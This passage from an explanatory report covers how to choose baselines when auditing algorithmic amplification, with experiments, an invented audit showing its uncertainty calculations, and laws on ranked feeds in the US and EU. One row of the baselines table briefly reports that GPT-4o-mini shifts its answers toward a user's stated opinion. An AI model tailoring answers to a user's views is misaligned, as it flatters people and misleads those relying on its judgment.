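| Classifier | AI | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | Person | 3.85 points |
| People | AI | 2.49 points |
| People | Person | 0.85 points |

Both the answers and the label contributed to the growth in bias over time. Dividing 6.4 by 0.85 would mean little, because 0.85 is so small and uncertain.

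The baseline depends on how much practice participants have had. The first group chose "more sad" 56.72% of the time in its first block, but only 51.87% afterwards. The 56.3% average with the classifier is therefore well above the level for practised participants but about the same as the level for beginners. The last block with the classifier exceeds both. The researchers did not retrain the classifier on the more biased answers, so they did not measure whether bias would keep growing beyond one pass from people to the classifier and back.

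In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated this by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.62 to 2.66 points. Working with an accurate algorithm instead improved people's judgment, reducing their average error from 15.03 to 13.48 points.

The last experiment used images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.36% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38.20% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns went from 28.42% to 27.28%. The pictures also moved participants' choices further from the actual American workforce, where about 44% of financial managers are men. Men of any race went from 53.7% of choices to 58.4%. Participants answered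 soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts.

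## How to choose and report a baseline

Each baseline in the eight cases helps to answer a particular question, but depends on an assumption that failed, at least partly, in one of those cases.

| Baseline | Question | Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | What does ranking add to the accounts a user follows? | Ranking did not influence those follows | X, where seven weeks of ranking changed people's chronological feeds |
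| Random selection | Does the system favour this content over other available items? | The items come from the right pool | The ten-producer example, where shuffling the candidates favoured one producer |
| Popularity list | What does personalisation add to a list of widely liked items? | The list measures popularity | The film data, where the list used average ratings |
| User's history | Does the system move people away from their past choices? | Every history contains some of the content | Fan fiction, where many readers had never chosen stories with rare warnings |
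| Viewer's own choices | Would people see less of this without recommendations? | People chose without recommendations | YouTube, where the control bots replayed choices made with recommendations on screen |
| Sock puppet with another history | How strongly does the system respond to what an account watches? | Real viewers choose as the puppet does | YouTube puppets that accepted every recommendation |
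| Stated preference | Does the feed depart from what people say they want? | People choose from a neutral pool | Twitter, where half the pool came from the ranked feed |
| Another version of the system | What did a change to the system do? | Nothing else changed | Facebook, where election news may have affected the comparison |
| Training data | Does the model add to the skew in its data? | The examples resemble the prompts | Stable Diffusion, where captions often stated gender and prompts did not |
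| Population figures | Does the output misrepresent the world? | The official category matches the prompt | "A cleaner", which fits two categories with very different shares of women |
| Answer without the user's opinion | Does the user's opinion change the answer? | Only a user's opinion would have this effect | GPT-4o-mini, which also moved towards a third party's opinion |
| Human answers | Does the model do this more than people do? | The wording affects people and models alike | Moral dilemmas, where most models leaned towards "no" |

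Some of these baselines failed because the system had already influenced them, which usually makes amplification look smaller than it is. A baseline recorded before the system changed can reduce this error. Other baselines differed from the system in ways unrelated to the claim, such as caption wording. Such a mismatch can bias the result in either direction, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

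### Start from a decision

A baseline is easier to choose once the auditor has named the decision the result should inform. For untrustworthy content on Facebook, for example, the comparison relevant to banning ranking and the comparison relevant to removing the reshare button gave results with opposite signs.

The alternative should also be one that the platform could adopt. YouTube could adopt a page of the day's most-watched videos, but not a newest-first list of every upload. Stray and colleagues also mention a standard textbook recommender.

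A baseline that nobody would adopt, such as a shuffled list of candidates, can still help an auditor find the cause of amplification. But the auditor should not present the result as the benefit users would get from changing the system.

It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Otherwise, people can dismiss any increase as too small or call it alarming, depending on whether they like the result.

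### Fix the label, unit and time horizon

The auditor should fix the content label, the unit and the time horizon before looking at the results. Otherwise, the auditor could choose whichever ones give a convenient answer. On Twitter, the party gap appeared for parties as groups but not for individual politicians. On Facebook, measuring segregation by website led to a different conclusion about ranking than measuring it by story.

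Choosing the unit includes deciding whether each exposure or each user counts equally. Suppose one user views 900 posts, 20% of them hostile, and nine other users view 100 posts each, 2% of them hostile. Hostile posts make up 11% of all exposures on the platform but only 3.8% of the average user's feed. The second figure is closer to what most people experience.

The report should give the dates of the measurement and, if possible, the version of the system. Wisniak and Belli think a static number is of little use on a platform that changes in real time, especially during elections or wars. They propose dashboards that update almost at once, limited to public figures because tracking every account would be technically impossible and bad for privacy. These dashboards would quickly reveal a sudden change to the ranking, but the latest number would not show how people adapt over several months.

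### Share or total, ratio or difference

The share is the better measure when the concern is balance, for example whether a feed gives a fair picture of political opinion. The total matters more when each exposure can do harm, as with advertisements for fraudulent investments. Someone who sees ten of these a day is in more danger than someone who sees five, even if the ten are a smaller share of a longer feed.

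The choice between a ratio and a difference matters less if the auditor publishes both underlying rates. Readers can calculate the ratio and the difference from rates of 12% and 8%, but they can't recover either rate from an amplification figure of +50% alone.

### Test the measure on a system that should score zero

Some measures show amplification where there is none, so the auditor should test the measure on a case where the right answer is known. For a feed, the simplest test is to divide users of the same feed into two random groups and treat one as the baseline. For a language or image model, the auditor can compare two batches of output from the same prompt.

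A measure based on users' histories needs a different test. The auditor can split each user's history in half at random and treat one half as the recommendations and the other as the baseline. For example, a reader may have liked 40 stories, none of which has a warning for racism. Kovacs and colleagues add one invented story with the warning to a history that has none, so the baseline half grows from 20 stories to 21 and the baseline share is 4.8%. The other half has no stories with the warning, so the measure comes out at −100% even though no recommender was involved.

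A measure that always returned zero would pass these tests, so the auditor should also test it on a system with a known effect. One example is a copy of the baseline feed with conspiracy posts added until their share is 20% higher. The measure should then return about +20%.

Finally, the auditor should report at least two baselines, preferably with different weaknesses. Labour statistics and matched training captions make a good pair, for example, because a badly chosen job category affects only the labour statistics baseline and an unusual caption affects only the caption baseline. If the two baselines disagree, the difference may show where the effect comes from.

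### An invented audit

A regulator is deciding whether to require a social network to make a chronological feed the default. It will act if ranking adds at least two conspiracy posts per hundred posts shown. With the network's help, an auditor randomly assigns each of 300 users to one of three feeds for four weeks: the usual ranked feed, a chronological feed, or a ranked feed with posts only from followed accounts. Raters then label 100 randomly chosen exposures per user without knowing which feed they came from.

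| | Ranked | Chronological | Ranked, followed accounts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled exposures | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conspiracy posts among them | 1,200 | 800 | 900 |
| Share | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| Posts viewed per user per day | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Conspiracy posts per user per day | 24 | 8 | 18 |

The share of conspiracy posts is 1.5 times as high in the ranked feed as in the chronological feed (+50%), a difference of 4 percentage points. Users of the ranked feed also view twice as many posts, so they see 3 times as many conspiracy posts in total (+200%).

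The last row is correct only if heavy users see the same mix of posts as everybody else. Suppose half of the ranked-feed users viewed 300 posts a day with 20% conspiracy content, and the other half viewed 100 posts a day with 4%. The averages would still be 200 posts and 12%, which multiply to 24 conspiracy posts a day, but users would actually see an average of 32. The auditor should therefore estimate each user's daily number of conspiracy posts first and then average across users.

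The next step is to calculate how uncertain these figures are. If all the exposures were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) = 0.0042, or 0.42 points

But a user who sees one conspiracy post is likely to see others, so 100 exposures of one person contain less information than one exposure each of 100 people. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

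design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of labelled exposures per user, and ρ measures how similar one user's exposures are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than exposures of different users, and 1 if each user sees either only conspiracy posts or none. With m = 100 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The standard error grows by a factor of 3.3, the square root of the design effect, to about 1.4 points.

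| Ranked relative to chronological | Estimate | 95% interval, exposures treated as independent | 95% interval, allowing for repeated exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in share | 4 points | 3.2 to 4.8 | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Ratio of shares | 1.5 | 1.38 to 1.63 | 1.13 to 1.99 |

The total is even less certain, because people differ in how much they view as well as in what they see. If the standard deviation of users' daily numbers is 1.5 times the mean in both groups, the interval for the threefold increase is about 2.0 to 4.5.

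With real data, the auditor could estimate the intervals by bootstrapping. The auditor would draw 100 users from each group at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this several thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. Each draw has to include all of a user's exposures, because drawing exposures individually would bring back the error that the correction removes.

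The zero test would also reveal this error. If the auditor split the chronological group into random halves and treated exposures as independent, more than half of the splits would show a "significant" difference. With a correct interval, only about 5% would.

The result is good evidence that ranking raises the share of conspiracy posts, but it leaves some doubt about whether the increase reaches the regulator's threshold of 2 points. Labelling more exposures per user would hardly help. The 10,000 exposures in each group give about as much precision as 917 independent ones, and labelling 200 per user would raise that number only to 957. Recruiting twice as many users would raise it to about 1,835.

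Another remedy, based on the second baseline, is to remove posts from strangers. This would lower the share from 12% to 9%, three quarters of the reduction from a chronological feed. But people would still view 200 posts a day, so they would see only 6 fewer conspiracy posts a day, compared with 16 fewer with a chronological feed. The interval for the 3-point difference, 0.2 to 5.8, is too wide to show which remedy reduces the share more.

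Stray and colleagues suggest replacing the word "amplified" with a plain statement of how much further something spread under one system than it would have under another. The auditor could write:

"Over four weeks, conspiracy posts made up 12% of what users saw in the ranked feed and 8% in a randomly assigned chronological feed, a difference of 4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 6.7). Ranked-feed users also viewed twice as many posts overall, so they saw about three times as many conspiracy posts per day (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5)."

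The headline "Algorithm triples conspiracy content" would be correct about the total, but many readers would think the share had tripled.

### When to count exposures instead

For plainly harmful content, comparison with a baseline can obscure how many people saw it. If a ranked feed shows a video of a terrorist attack to 2 million people, and a chronological feed would have shown it to 4 million, amplification is −50%. That sounds like success, but 2 million people still saw the video, and few people would find that acceptable just because another design would have shown it to more.

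Counting is also easier, since it needs no holdout group or simulation. It can guide action while a post is still spreading. Stray and colleagues mention rules that would slow sharing or require closer moderation once a post passes a certain number of views. Wisniak and Belli suggest measuring the share of an account's exposure that comes from people who do not follow it, which also needs no alternative feed.

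The main objection is that a count does not predict what a change would do. Someone who knew only that 2 million people saw the video in a ranked feed might propose a ban on ranking, which in this example would double the audience. Counts also rise and fall with a platform's number of users, so a lower count may only mean that users are leaving. Legal limits on exposure could also come close to banning the content. Stray and colleagues warn that a law that treats amplification as mere distribution could conflict with free speech and even restrict accurate information about public health. This concern is much weaker for content that is already illegal than for conspiracy posts, since people disagree about which posts count as conspiracy posts.

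A count is therefore enough to show that a problem deserves attention, but choosing a remedy requires a comparison. The difference between two totals can serve both purposes. If the invented network has a million users, its ranked feed produces 24 million exposures to conspiracy posts a day. A chronological feed would produce 8 million, which is 16 million fewer. This projection assumes that people would post and share the same things if everyone switched, which a trial with 100 users per feed can't test.

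### What the law treats as the alternative

Lawmakers who want to restrict ranked feeds also need a baseline, because they must decide which feeds to exempt. The US Senate's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021) would have changed Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for their users' posts. A service would have lost this protection in certain civil rights and terrorism cases if it had used an algorithm to rank or recommend the content.

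The bill exempted any order that is "obvious, understandable, and transparent to a reasonable user", including sorting by time, by average rating or number of reviews, alphabetically, at random, and by views or downloads. It also exempted searches, and services with 10 million or fewer monthly users.

These orders can produce very different feeds. On the invented video service in the opening table, the bill would have exempted the most-popular list but not the personalised feed, which had half the share of sensitive content. The exemption depended on whether users could understand the order, not on how much harmful content they would see.

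The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act*, and it does not seem to have been reintroduced. A later bill, reproduced in AGORA's *S3193 Algorithm Accountability Act 2025* (2025), was still a proposal in February 2026. It would make platforms liable for foreseeable injuries and deaths caused by their recommenders, and it exempts only chronological order and initial search results. But it covers only recommenders that use personal data, so a popularity list that is the same for everyone would probably fall outside it even without an exemption.

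Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, quoted in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data. It does not specify what that version should be, and some platforms chose a chronological feed of followed accounts. On YouTube, users have to turn off their watch history and then get a landing page with no videos, according to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) from the digital rights group EDRi. An auditor could not calculate an amplification ratio using that page as the baseline, because the denominator would be zero. EDRi suggests filling the page with popular or currently most-watched videos, which would also give auditors something to measure.

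This option is also not the default, so users get the profiled feed unless they change the setting. EDRi argues that other articles imply a default without profiling, but concedes that the text does not explicitly require one. Fabbri (2026) points out in *Ineffective by design* that the European Commission has not yet explained how platforms should offer the choice.

Dutch courts have filled part of this gap. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. An appeal court upheld the order in March 2026. In August, Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group that had sued, wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that Meta now seemed to comply, although its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court was still pending. The order also matters for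 research, because if the app keeps returning participants in the baseline group to the profiled feed, the comparison would understate the effect of profiling.

In a case about fraudulent advertising, a Frankfurt court held on 16 September 2026 that Meta had lost the protection hosts normally have for content uploaded by users, because it controlled distribution. The court added that purely chronological feeds would probably keep that protection, because users select what they see. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, notes that Bluesky, one of the court's examples, has had a personalised feed since 2023.

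In November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would mostly require an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

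California goes further for minors. SB 976 requires parental permission for personalised feeds, and a newer law, AB 1709, bans popular platforms from showing them to anyone under 16. Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging AB 1709 in federal court, according to Calvert's *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposes SB 976 on free speech grounds in a case brought by Meta (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*).

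*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a judge refused to block SB 976, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech. A feed that literally mirrored its users' interests would have 0% amplification relative to what they want. But in 2023, adult participants said they did not want about a fifth of the political tweets that Twitter's ranked feed showed them.
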